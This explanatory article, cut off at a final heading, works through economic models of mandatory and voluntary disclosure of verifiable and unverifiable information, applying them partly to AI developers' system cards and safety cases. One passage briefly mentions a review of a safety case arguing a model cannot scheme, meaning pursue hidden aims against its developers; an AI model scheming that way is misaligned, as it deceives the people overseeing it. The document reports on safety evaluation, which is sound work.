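# Mandatory and voluntary disclosure of unverifiable information, and when a duty to disclose lowers what readers learn

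## Hard information, soft information and what a disclosure rule can demand

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to report information to people outside the firm. Securities law requires listed companies to publish accounts, and newer statutes require the developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks. Voluntary disclosure is whatever a firm reports without such a duty. The usual argument for a duty is that investors, customers and regulators make better decisions when firms have to report what they know. This argument is fairly easy to make for facts that outsiders can check. It is harder to make for forecasts and judgements of risk, because a law can compel a firm to make a statement about next year but is much less able to ensure that the firm believes it. In some models built by economists and accounting researchers, a duty to make such statements leaves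 readers knowing less than if the firm had been free to stay silent.

*Silence* here means making no report on a matter where reporting is voluntary. A *mandate* is a legal duty to report on a given matter, so it rules out silence.

Most of the models start with a manager who knows something about the firm's value that investors do not. The manager sends a report or stays silent, and the investors then set a price. In the version that *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2018) describes as standard, the price equals the firm's expected value given all public information, including the manager's silence if there is no report. The investors know that the manager wants a high price, and they interpret every report with that in mind.

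Models differ in how much the manager wants a high price. Most assume he wants the highest price he can get, whatever the firm is worth. Hummel and colleagues find this too stark. They point to Warren Buffett, who wrote in 1988 that he wanted Berkshire Hathaway's shares to trade close to their real value, and to managers who warn investors early because they fear lawsuits after a sudden fall. Still, the disclosure problem arises only because the manager and investors want somewhat different things. The same structure fits an AI developer if a regulator or customer replaces the investors and a decision to permit or buy a product replaces the price.

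### Hard and soft information

Information is *hard* if an outsider can verify it when the firm reports it, and *soft* if an outsider cannot. A company's cash holdings are hard information, since an auditor can count the cash or ask the bank, while its forecast of next year's sales is soft. For an AI developer, a published score on a test that others can rerun is hard, and a judgement that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe is soft.

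Regulators have mostly followed this line. Versano (2021) observes in *Silence can be golden* that most of what public firms must disclose is relatively hard, such as historical figures, while the law typically leaves forward-looking information to the firm's discretion. The voluntary part is still substantial. Hummel and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate that managers' earnings forecasts supply about 55% of accounting-based information and account for about 16% of the quarterly variance in the average firm's stock return.

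The line between hard and soft information is blurry. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, which guides the writers of international accounting standards, treats information as verifiable when "different knowledgeable and independent observers could reach consensus" that a depiction is faithful, even if they don't agree completely. An auditor can verify cash directly by counting it. To verify the value of stock in a warehouse, the auditor checks the quantities and unit costs and redoes the calculation. This verification is indirect and doesn't settle which method to use. If a firm owns an asset that rarely trades, a receipt shows what the firm paid, but estimating the asset's current value, which is more useful, takes judgement.

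Iván Marinovic, an accounting professor at Stanford, defines hard information slightly differently in an interview with Chipman (2016). He calls information hard once a firm has paid an auditor, a rating agency or some other disinterested party to certify it. On this view, much soft information is soft only because nobody has yet paid to check it, though some, like the value of a brand, can never become hard. A legislator who dislikes soft reports can therefore pay for checking or require it in some cases but not in others.

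Soft information can also become verifiable with time. Outsiders can check a sales forecast made in January against actual sales a year later. Hummel and colleagues note that 78% of managers' earnings forecasts are quantitative, so investors can compare them with actual earnings, and a forecast not made in good faith can bring penalties for fraud. The *Conceptual Framework* says that some forward-looking information may be verifiable only in a later period, "if at all", and recommends that firms disclose the assumptions and methods behind it.

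A judgement of catastrophic risk is almost impossible to verify, even years later. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and a critic puts it at 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90% if the developer is right and about 60% if the critic is. Ten such years would therefore shift the odds towards the developer's estimate by a factor of only 1.5, and by then the model would be long obsolete.

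Test scores can also be softer than they look. An outsider can rerun a test only with the same version of the model, the same questions and the same set-up. If the developer withholds any of these, readers have to rely mostly on its word. Even a perfect rerun confirms only the published score. If the developer ran the test in ten ways and published the most reassuring result, the rerun will reproduce that result without revealing the other nine.

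### The documents AI developers publish

A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI model can do, especially whether it can do dangerous things such as carry out a cyberattack. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Developers now write some of their public documents with legal duties in mind. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

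The safety case, the most ambitious of these documents, comes from engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies. Outsiders have also begun to examine actual safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns an argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them from its developers.

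Safety cases mix hard and soft information by design. The evidence listed in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes test results, comparisons with a baseline and records from real-world operation, as well as structured expert judgement where the test evidence is incomplete. Even the simplest kind of argument, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes to Buhl and colleagues, uses both: a developer uses evaluations to show that a system lacks some dangerous ability. Suppose the model failed fifty hacking tasks. That result is hard information if others can rerun the tasks, but the conclusion also depends on a judgement that a model which fails them would be no help to a real attacker. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", the engineers' name for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

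Some published commitments depend almost entirely on judgement. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company withholds a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. An outsider might confirm that the group met, but no procedure would let them repeat the judgement and get the same answer.

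### What a false statement costs

What readers can learn from a report depends on how much the manager would have lost by lying. Economists have made three different assumptions about this, and much of the disagreement over disclosure mandates is about which one fits.

One approach, which Grossman and Milgrom took in separate 1981 papers, is to assume that a manager can withhold information but not misstate it. This suits facts that any reader can check, and economists call it *verifiable disclosure*. In the basic model, readers suspect the worst of any firm that stays silent, so every firm but the worst discloses. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

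At the other extreme is *cheap talk*, communication that readers cannot verify and that brings the speaker no direct penalty, whether true or false. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the reader's can still communicate this way, but only coarsely, by indicating which of several ranges the truth lies in.

A worked case of their model shows why. Suppose a firm is worth anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and its manager wants a price exactly 10 points above the true value. Investors can't rely on exact reports, because if they believed them, a manager whose firm is worth 40 would report 50. But suppose the manager says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 30. Investors price "low" at 15 and "high" at 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A manager whose firm is worth exactly 30 wants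 a price of 40, which is 25 points from either, so he is indifferent between them. Every manager below the boundary does better with "low" and every manager above it does better with "high", so the reports are informative even though nobody checks them. "High" covers more than twice as wide a range as "low", so good news is vaguer than bad news.

With a 10-point gap in interests, no finer division is credible. With a gap of 25 points or more, even the two words are not credible, and investors ignore whatever the manager says. The same happens if he wants the highest possible price, since he would then say "high" whatever he knew. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* shows that full revelation is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and that no useful information gets through when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

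Between the extremes, people can lie but expect to lose something by it. The *misreporting cost* is this expected loss, through penalties, lawsuits or damage to reputation. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model, and includes in it the effort of faking the numbers and people's dislike of lying. Each further exaggeration adds more to the cost than the last. In the outcome he studies, almost everyone overstates, and readers expect this and mark the reports down. They would mark down a truthful report too and think the firm worse than it is, so even a manager who would rather be honest inflates his report.

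*Reporting bias* is the gap between what a manager reports and what he knows, and it needn't mislead anyone. If every manager adds 10 points, readers subtract 10 and recover the truth. Readers lose information when firms of different value make the same report. On a scale that stops at 100, managers whose firms are worth 92 and 97 cannot both add 10, so both report 100 and readers can't tell them apart. Kartik finds this bunching at the top of the scale however costly lying is. More firms bunch as the cost falls, and as it approaches zero, reports become extremely inflated.

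Most soft information that a law might demand falls in this middle region. A quarterly earnings forecast has a fairly high misreporting cost, because the actual earnings arrive soon and a court can compare the two numbers. The cost is probably much lower for a statement that catastrophic risk is low, unless internal messages surface in which the firm's staff say otherwise.

### Measuring what readers learn

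*Informativeness* is how far reports and silences, taken together, move readers' estimates towards the truth. The variance of those estimates measures it. Informativeness is a better guide to what readers have lost than the number of reports or the size of the bias, since readers can correct for a bias they understand.

Take a firm worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Before any report, readers estimate 50. If they learn nothing, they still estimate 50 in every case, and the variance of their estimates is 0. If they learn everything, they estimate 0 half the time and 100 half the time, each 50 points from the average, and the variance is 50² = 2,500. Now let the report be "good" or "bad" and correct four times in five. Readers then estimate 80 after "good" and 20 after "bad", each 30 points from the average, and informativeness is 900. The missing 1,600 is the average squared error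 that remains, because the two always add up to the variance of the value itself:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[V \mid r]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(V \mid r)\big]$$

Here $V$ is the firm's value and $r$ is what readers see, either a report or silence. In the cheap-talk case above, the words "low" and "high" give an informativeness of 525 out of a possible 833, or 63%, which is quite a lot for two unverifiable words.

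Informativeness includes what readers learn from silence as well as from reports. Suppose that firms worth 100 announce it, firms worth 0 keep quiet, and readers know this. Half the firms never report, yet informativeness is the full 2,500. If a mandate instead makes every firm report, and every firm writes "100", the number of reports doubles but readers learn nothing from them.

The measure treats errors in either direction alike, but a regulator may mind missing one dangerous model far more than delaying several harmless ones. More information for investors can also come with worse decisions inside the firm. Edmans, Heinle and Huang show in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* that publishing more hard information, such as earnings, can increase the total available to investors and still harm the business, because real efficiency depends on the balance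 between hard and soft information.

### How a mandate can leave readers with less

Requiring managers to disclose soft information can reduce what readers learn by making reports vaguer or less truthful. A manager who would have stayed silent must now write something, and a stock phrase or an overly optimistic forecast may satisfy the law. If readers cannot distinguish his report from a sincere one, they discount both. In Versano's model, a mandate to disclose soft information makes disclosure more frequent but lowers its quality.

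Voluntary reports may also disappear because the law requires other disclosures, an effect called *crowding out*. An AI developer that used to describe its near misses voluntarily in a system card might cut the card back to the items on a statutory list, particularly if its lawyers regard every additional sentence as a liability. Readers could then be worse off even if every required item were accurate.

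Finally, firms may find out less. Most of the models assume that the manager already has his information, but in practice he has to gather it. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changes Crawford and Sobel's setting so that the sender acquires information before speaking. Einhorn and Ziv (2007), in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities*, connect a firm's disclosure strategy with the information it gathers. A developer that must publish every alarming test result has a reason not to run the test. This loss is the hardest to detect from outside. Readers can check a forecast against later sales figures and compare this year's system card with last year's, but they have no result to examine if nobody ran the test.

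## The view that silence gives itself away, so a mandate adds little

Even a mandate that does no harm may be unnecessary, because unraveling may already lead firms to report. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces the unraveling argument, which Grossman and Milgrom made in 1981, to a 1980 paper by Grossman and Hart.

Suppose again that firms are worth anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. Every manager knows what his firm is worth, can prove it for free and wants the highest price he can get. If nobody reports, investors price every firm at 50. A manager whose firm is worth 80 can get a higher price by proving it, and so can every manager above 50. Once they report, the silent firms are those worth between 0 and 50, so investors price them at 25. Managers between 25 and 50 now gain by reporting, which lowers the price of the remaining silent firms to 12.5, then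 to 6.25, and so on.

These rounds need not actually happen, because managers and investors can work out in advance where they lead. If every firm below some value $t$ stays silent, investors value silent firms at $t/2$, and the firms between $t/2$ and $t$ would do better to report. So $t = 0$ is the only threshold at which no firm gains by changing its decision. Readers then learn every firm's value, and informativeness is at its maximum of 833. A mandate would only make the worst firm report, and readers had already interpreted its silence correctly.

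The argument requires a price that responds to every small improvement in what investors believe. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study readers who have only a few possible actions. In a case adapted from their opening example, a seller profits only if a buyer chooses the expensive version of a product, which she does if she expects quality of at least 75 out of 100. The seller can prove that quality is "at least 50" without giving the exact figure. If every seller above 50 does this, the buyer expects 75 on average and buys. A seller with quality 90 has no reason to prove it, because he makes the sale anyway. The buyer therefore buys many products with quality between 50 and 75, which she would have refused had she known their quality.

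Full disclosure is also a possible outcome of that game, so we can't tell from theory alone how much the buyer will learn. But the example matters for regulators, who must often choose between permitting something and refusing it. A duty to give the exact figure would help the buyer here, even though the seller's claim is true and verifiable.

### Two reasons why firms stay silent

In real markets many firms stay silent, and economists have two standard explanations. The first, from Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), is that disclosure is costly, because a firm may have to pay an auditor or its report may help competitors.

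Let the cost be 10. A manager whose firm is worth $t$ gets $t - 10$ after paying for a report. If every firm below $t$ is silent, he gets $t/2$ by staying silent too. The disclosure threshold is the value at which he is indifferent:

$$t - 10 = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 20.$$

Firms worth more than 20 report, and investors price the silent ones at 10. A firm worth 30 gets 20 after costs, which is more than 10, while a firm worth 15 would get only 5, so it stays silent.

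Readers lose very little in this case. They know the exact value of four firms in five and that the rest are worth between 0 and 20. Informativeness is 827 out of a possible 833. A mandate would recover the remaining 1%, but a fifth of all firms would have to pay 10 each for it. This is probably the best case for the view that a mandate adds little.

The result holds only when the cost of reporting is small compared with the differences between firms. In this example the threshold is always twice the cost. At a cost of 30, firms below 60 stay silent and informativeness falls to 653, or 78% of the maximum. At 50 or more, no firm reports, so readers would learn a lot from a mandate, but complying would cost the firms a lot. A legislator may care less than a manager about the cost of helping a competitor, because the competitor gains part of what the reporting firm loses, whereas an auditor's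 time is a cost to society.

The second explanation is that some managers have nothing to report. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) assumed that reporting is free but that investors don't know whether a given manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so he stays silent. A manager with bad news can then stay silent too, because investors can't tell the two apart.

Suppose that half of managers are informed. The silent firms then include all those with uninformed managers, which are worth 50 on average. They also include the firms below the threshold $t$ whose managers are informed, which are worth $t/2$ on average. Investors price silence at the weighted average of these two groups:

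$$P = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 50 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{t}{100} \cdot \tfrac{t}{2}}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{t}{100}}$$

Because reporting is free, the manager at the threshold is indifferent when $P = t$. Substituting and simplifying gives

$$t^2 + 200t - 10{,}000 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 100(\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 41.4.$$

So 41% of informed managers hide what they know. Investors price every silent firm at 41.4, which is too high for a firm whose manager knows it is worth 10 and too low for most firms whose managers know nothing.

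Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, start from the general result that there is a single threshold, which lies below the average value and falls as more managers become informed. It falls rather slowly. If a share $q$ of managers is uninformed and all values are equally likely, the threshold is $100\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is 24 when 10% are uninformed. Even when 99% of managers are informed, and everyone knows it, informed managers whose firms are worth less than 9 do better by staying silent than by reporting.

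A mandate could add much more in Dye's setting. If every informed manager reported and readers knew who the uninformed ones were, informativeness would be 417, the most that half the managers can supply. Under voluntary reporting it is only 261. But a regulator faces the same problem as investors, since a manager who is hiding something can tell either one that he has no information. A mandate would recover the missing information only if the regulator could find out who knew what, for instance by obtaining internal documents. The same problem seems likely to arise with AI developers, since readers of a system card often can't know which tests the developer ran.

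### How people read silence

Both explanations keep the original argument's assumption that readers are as suspicious of silence as they should be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory. In their game, a sender decides whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acts on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked both players what they believed about each other.

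Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback, so the process stopped early even in a simple game.

In the 0–100 example, a minority of credulous investors is enough to keep some firms silent. Suppose that disclosure is free and every manager is informed, but a quarter of investors ignore silence and value a silent firm at 50. The rest reason correctly, and the price is the average of what investors think. The threshold then solves $t = \tfrac14 \cdot 50 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{t}{2}$, which gives 20, the same as with a disclosure cost of 10. But investors now pay 20 for silent firms that are worth 10 on average, whereas with the disclosure cost they paid 10. A mandate would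 therefore protect credulous investors from overpaying, a benefit that is missing from models where everyone reasons correctly.

The finding about feedback raises some doubt about how far this applies to professional investors, who see the consequences of their guesses all the time. The best evidence on them comes from earnings calls, in which a company's managers take questions from analysts. The questions make silence noticeable, because everyone on the call can hear when a manager doesn't answer one.

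Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010), in *Does Silence Speak?*, hand-labelled transcripts of conference calls that American listed firms held in 2004. They found that managers regularly leave questions unanswered and that investors interpret this negatively. Firm size, recent performance, the risk of lawsuits and the chief executive's stake in the share price were among the best predictors of whether managers would refuse to answer. Later researchers automated the labelling. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*, used linguistic analysis and found that about 11% of analysts' questions get a non-answer, a rate that is stable over time and similar across industries. Wöbbeking, in *Analysis of earnings calls*, studied 1.2 million answers and reports that a company's share price falls shortly after its managers dodge questions or give muddled replies.

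These results fit the models with a disclosure cost or uninformed managers better than they fit complete unraveling, in which only the worst firms would refuse. They show that investors mark a firm down for silence, but not that they mark it down enough. The effect of the refusal itself is also hard to isolate, because managers probably dodge more questions when the news is bad, and some of that news may reach investors through the rest of the call.

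Investors can also mark a firm down for its silence without learning what it is worth. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, used two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, to find refusals to answer in 10,976 calls by S&P 500 companies between 2019 and 2024. A refusal could sharpen analysts' forecasts by signalling bad news, or it could leave them guessing. The second effect dominated, and after calls with more refusals, analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate and further apart. Direct refusals seem to account for most of the effect. The measure is fairly noisy, since GPT-4 flagged about 23% more conversations than Llama did, but the two models showed similar trends.

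Dye's model can explain this finding. When half of managers are uninformed, silence lowers investors' estimate of the firm's value from 50 to 41.4 but barely reduces their uncertainty, with the standard deviation falling from 28.9 to 28.4. With a disclosure cost of 10 instead, it would fall to 5.8. So if managers refuse to disclose for many different reasons, readers can be right on average to treat silence as bad news and still know very little about any particular firm.

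### Private costs and noisy readers

The classic models treat a cost of disclosure and a lack of information as separate reasons for silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines them by supposing that each manager has his own cost of disclosure, which he knows and investors don't. If the cost is the same for everyone, this is Verrecchia's model. If it is either zero or infinite, it is Dye's, because a manager with an infinite cost stays silent, just like one with nothing to report. A manager discloses when his firm's value, minus his own cost, is at least the price investors would pay for the firm if he stayed silent.

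Suppose the cost is either 0 or 20, with equal probability, so that the average is still 10. The same steps as before give a price of silence of 14.1. Managers whose cost is 0 report if their firms are worth more than 14.1, and managers whose cost is 20 report only if their firms are worth more than 34.1. About 24% of firms stay silent, compared with 20% when everyone's cost is 10. This agrees with the paper's more general finding that, when costs are low or firm values vary a lot, uncertainty about costs makes disclosure less likely.

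Some firms also volunteer bad news in this example. A firm worth 18 stays silent when everyone's cost is 10, but here it reports if reporting is free. Bertomeu and colleagues estimated their model on managers' earnings forecasts and found many that were worse than investors had expected. A single fixed cost would have ruled out such forecasts. Their estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary considerably between firms. If so, a mandate burdens some firms much more than others, and a regulator can't tell from a firm's silence whether it has bad news or a high cost.

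They also show that, contrary to a common belief, a positive cost doesn't always produce silence in the fixed-cost model. If disastrously low values are common enough, the average silent firm would be worth so little that every manager pays to disclose rather than have their firm mistaken for one.

Noise can have the same effect. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), a firm pays to publish a verified report, but investors read it with an error that the firm can't predict. Investors can't fully distinguish the weakest firms that report from the better ones, so on average they overprice the weakest. This gives weak firms an extra reason to report. In the standard model without noise, any positive reporting cost keeps some firms silent, but with noise every firm reports if the cost is below a critical level. When the cost and the noise are both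 as large as the standard deviation of firm value, full disclosure is the only outcome.

As an extreme case, suppose values again run evenly from 0 to 100, and investors can see that a firm has filed a report but can't understand it. If the firms above $t$ report, investors price all of them at $(t+100)/2$ and the silent firms at $t/2$. The difference is 50 wherever the threshold lies, so every firm files if filing costs less than 50, and readers learn nothing. Real reports are easier to read, but the example shows why a high rate of voluntary reporting isn't by itself evidence that a mandate is unnecessary. Bertomeu and colleagues themselves note that when reports are noisy, how often firms disclose doesn't determine how much investors know.

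Above the critical cost there are two possible outcomes, one with high disclosure and one with low, and in the high-disclosure outcome, disclosure increases with the cost. In the extreme case where investors see only whether a firm has reported, suppose now that firm values follow a bell curve. If reporting costs two standard deviations of firm value, either about 91% of firms report or about 9% do. At 2.2 standard deviations, the figures are about 95% and 5%.

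When almost every firm reports, investors assume that a silent firm is terrible. If the cost of reporting rises, the manager at the threshold between reporting and silence will still pay it only if being taken for a silent firm is even worse than before. The silent firms must therefore be fewer and worse, which means more firms must be reporting.

It is unclear how seriously to take the outcome in which disclosure rises with cost. If slightly more firms than expected stayed silent, silence would look less damning, so more firms would choose it and the market would move towards the outcome with little disclosure. Firms also prefer that outcome, because they avoid the cost of disclosing and investors think better of silence. Bertomeu and colleagues don't commit to either outcome. Their model would help explain why researchers haven't found a consistent relationship between the competitive cost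 of disclosure and how much firms disclose. It would also explain why many large companies buy environmental and social ratings that critics call expensive and unreliable, since a company without a rating looks worse.

### What changes when nobody can check the report

All of these models, like Grossman's and Milgrom's, concern verifiable disclosure. Even in the 2026 model with noise, the firm's report is verified, though investors then misread it.

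The argument fails in its first round when information is soft. If the manager whose firm is worth 80 can't prove it and there is no penalty for lying, his report is cheap talk, which investors ignore when every manager wants the highest possible price. He gains nothing by speaking, so investors learn nothing from his silence either. *Covert learning and disclosure* notes that several papers have found that unraveling breaks down when information is only partly verifiable, meaning that some senders have no message that distinguishes them from all the others regardless of what the reader believes. Forecasts have this problem because any manager can report any number.

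Unverifiable statements can be credible if they are expensive enough to make. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu and colleagues describe an outcome in which a firm too poor to pay for verification publicly spends its entire value to support an unverified claim. Investors believe the claim because a firm that exaggerated would have to spend correspondingly more and would still end up with nothing. This is possible in theory, but it is hard to imagine a firm doing it.

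Lying costs are the more realistic route. Einhorn and Ziv have shown that a disclosure threshold survives when managers can lie at a cost. Liang and Carrasco Kind found that managers on earnings calls are more likely to leave questions about the future unanswered, and most answers to such questions would be unverifiable. If lying cost nothing, a manager could give a false but reassuring answer and avoid the fall in the share price. That managers refuse to answer suggests that they expect a false answer to hurt them later, perhaps in court or in the next quarter's call.

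## The view that managers should be free to stay silent about soft information

If managers refuse to answer a question because a false answer could hurt them later, a law against refusing will push some of them into giving the false answer. This is the main worry about requiring managers to disclose soft information. Versano's trade-off between the frequency and the quality of soft reports supports a rule that requires firms to report what outsiders can verify and lets managers decide whether to disclose the rest.

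Readers could lose by receiving more reports, even though they can ignore the bad ones. Blackwell's theorem implies that a single decision-maker never does worse with more precise information. But Stocken (2012), in *Strategic Accounting Disclosure*, a survey of the models in this field, points out that the theorem fails when several people respond strategically to one another. This applies to forecasts because the manager chooses his words with his readers in mind.

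### A hundred firms

The following example is this reference's own, not Versano's. It shows how the quality of reports can fall so far that readers learn less with a mandate than without one.

Suppose that of 100 firms, 50 are good and worth 100, and 50 are bad and worth 0. Each manager knows which kind he runs, wants the highest price he can get and can say only "good" or "bad". Nobody can check the claim when he makes it, but a manager who calls a bad firm good expects to lose 40 through lawsuits or damage to his reputation. Sixty of the firms, 30 good and 30 bad, have reasons for silence unrelated to their value, such as lawyers who forbid all forecasts.

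When silence is allowed, only the other 40 firms have a decision to make. The 20 good ones say "good". If all 20 bad ones kept quiet, investors would pay 100 for a firm that claimed to be good and 37.5 for a silent one. A bad firm would then do better by lying, which would bring it 60 after the cost. As more bad firms lie, the claim becomes less valuable and silence becomes more valuable, because fewer of the silent firms are bad. The process stops at five liars, where a bad firm gets 40 either way:

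$$\frac{20 \times 100}{25} - 40 \;=\; 40 \;=\; \frac{30 \times 100}{75}$$

Investors pay 80 for each of the 25 firms that claim to be good and 40 for each of the 75 that stay silent. Informativeness is 300 out of a possible 2,500, so readers learn only a little.

Now suppose the law requires every firm to say "good" or "bad". A bad firm that tells the truth gets 0. If it lies, it gets at least 10, because investors pay 50 for a firm that claims to be good even when all 50 bad firms lie, and the expected loss from lying is 40. So all 100 firms say "good", and informativeness is 0. There are four times as many reports as before, but the share of "good" claims that are true falls from 80% to 50%, which is what readers would have guessed without any reports. Managers' total expected losses from lying rise from 200 to 2,000.

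The mandate does this damage by taking away silence, a bad firm's best honest option. Investors pay 40 for a silent firm because many firms have innocent reasons for silence. When bad firms can get that price by staying silent, only five find lying worthwhile. Under the mandate, a bad firm that doesn't lie has to confess and gets 0, so all the bad firms lie.

If lying is expensive enough, the comparison reverses. The table gives the outcome at different costs. Fractions of a firm are averages.

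| Cost of a false "good" | Liars, silence allowed | Informativeness, silence allowed | Liars, mandate | Informativeness, mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 11.4 | 86 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 300 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 437 | 50 | 0 |
| 62.5 | 0 | 625 | 30 | 625 |
| 80 | 0 | 625 | 12.5 | 1,500 |
| 90 | 0 | 625 | 5.6 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 625 | 0 | 2,500 |

The two regimes are equally informative when lying costs 62.5. A lie then brings a bad firm 100 − 62.5 = 37.5, the same as silence, so nobody lies when silence is allowed. Raising the cost further has no effect under discretion, because the sixty silent firms still won't speak, but under a mandate it leads more bad firms to admit the truth instead of lying. A legislator choosing between the regimes therefore needs an estimate of what a false statement costs, which is very hard to get when the statement is a judgement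 of risk.

The example also depends on how many firms have innocent reasons for silence. If none did, investors would know that every silent firm was bad and would pay nothing for it, so the mandate would make no difference. If 30 firms had such reasons instead of 60, and lying cost 40, then 15 bad firms would lie, investors would pay 70 for "good" and 30 for silence, and informativeness would be 400. The break-even cost would rise to about 77. Discretion therefore helps readers most when there are enough innocently silent firms to make silence a worthwhile alternative to lying for bad firms, but not so many that hardly any firm speaks. Firms may be innocently silent because disclosure is costly or because they lack information, the two standard explanations of silence.

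Versano shows that leaving disclosure unregulated is most valuable when managers receive bonuses that start only above a minimum level of performance and stop growing at a cap, as real bonuses often do. The 100-firm example can reproduce the effect of the cap, but not that of the minimum. Suppose that a manager's bonus equals the share price but cannot exceed 60, and that lying costs him 40, as before. A lie now brings him at most 20, while silence brings 37.5, so nobody lies when silence is allowed, and informativeness rises from 300 to 625. Under a mandate the cap has no effect. A lie still brings 10 and a confession brings nothing, so every bad firm lies and readers learn nothing.

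### Exaggeration that readers can undo

In the example, lying destroys information because a bad firm makes the same claim as a good one. If managers can choose any number, they may all exaggerate and still make different claims. Einhorn and Ziv (2010) study this case in *Biased Voluntary Disclosure* by letting managers lie in the standard models of silence, which include a cost of disclosure and some uninformed managers.

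In their model, the firm's value follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. An informed manager sees a signal $s$ equal to that value plus some noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. He can report any number $r$, but misreporting costs him $c(r-s)^2$, so an overstatement twice as large costs four times as much. Under a mandate, every manager overstates by the same amount:

$$b = \frac{\sigma^2}{2c(\sigma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)}$$

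The formula comes from the manager exaggerating until the cost of one more point, $2cb$, equals the gain in price. Investors know that the manager's signal is noisy, so they raise the price by only $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ for each extra point in the report. If the noise has the same variance as the value, the price rises by half a point, and with $c = 0.05$ the bias is $0.5/0.1 = 5$.

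Investors can work this out, so they subtract 5 from every report and recover the manager's signal exactly. Exaggerating costs the manager 1.25 and gains him nothing, but as in Kartik's model he keeps doing it because an honest report would leave the price 2.5 too low. Einhorn and Ziv credit this result to Stein (1989), who showed that the option to bias their reports can leave managers worse off.

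The trap is worse for managers when lying carries a smaller penalty. At $c = 0.005$, each manager overstates by 50 and loses 12.5 as a result. Readers still learn everything the managers know, because they subtract 50 from each report instead of 5.

When silence is allowed, a manager reports only if his signal is above a threshold, and the bias varies. The manager exactly at the threshold doesn't exaggerate at all. Everyone with a worse signal is silent, so there is nobody below him from whom he needs to distinguish himself. A manager slightly above the threshold has to exaggerate a little, or those just below him would find it worthwhile to copy his report. The next manager has to stay ahead of him, and so on up the scale. In the case where the mandated bias is 5, the bias grows with the signal according to

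$$\frac{db}{ds} = \frac{5}{b} - 1, \qquad \text{starting from } b = 0 \text{ at the threshold.}$$

A manager whose signal is one point above the threshold adds about 2.5. At four points above he adds about 4, and at seven points about 4.5. The bias approaches 5 but never reaches it. A better signal always produces a higher report, so investors can still infer the signal from the report, but no longer by subtracting a constant.

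So a mandate increases the bias in every report, but this bias doesn't reduce what readers learn. They learn more, because they now hear from firms that would have stayed silent. Suppose that both variances are 200, that every manager is informed and that making a report, honest or not, costs 8. About half of managers then stay silent, and informativeness is 82. A mandate raises it to 100, the most that the managers' signals can supply.

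Einhorn and Ziv also find that the threshold is the same as it would be if lying were impossible. Since the manager at the threshold reports honestly, the penalty for lying doesn't affect his choice between reporting and silence. They therefore predict that changes in the penalties for misreporting should not affect how often managers volunteer information. If they are right, a legislator could punish false forecasts more severely without making managers disclose less often.

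That prediction depends on how investors would interpret a report that they expected no manager to make. Einhorn and Ziv assume that investors attribute such a report to whichever manager has most to gain from it. With other beliefs, the model has many more outcomes. In the most extreme one, every manager who reports overstates by 5, even the one at the threshold. Reporting then costs him an extra 1.25, so more managers stay silent. Halving $c$ would double both the bias and this extra cost, so weaker penalties would produce more silence. Korn (2004) and Kwon, Newman and Zang (2009) studied this outcome. Einhorn and Ziv reject it because the manager at the threshold could tone down his report without being mistaken for anyone worse. This seems reasonable, but it's hard to know how real investors would interpret an unexpected report.

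The model also assumes that a manager who has no information can't make a report, which fits soft information less well. Einhorn and Ziv argue that a manager can falsify the results of a laboratory test or a market study but can't invent a study that never took place, or at least couldn't produce evidence of it in court. That is plausible for a forecast based on documents, but a manager can report that a risk is low without ever having looked into it. A mandate to publish such judgements would bring in reports from managers with no information, and readers might not be able to tell these from the rest.

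### When there is a limit to what managers can claim

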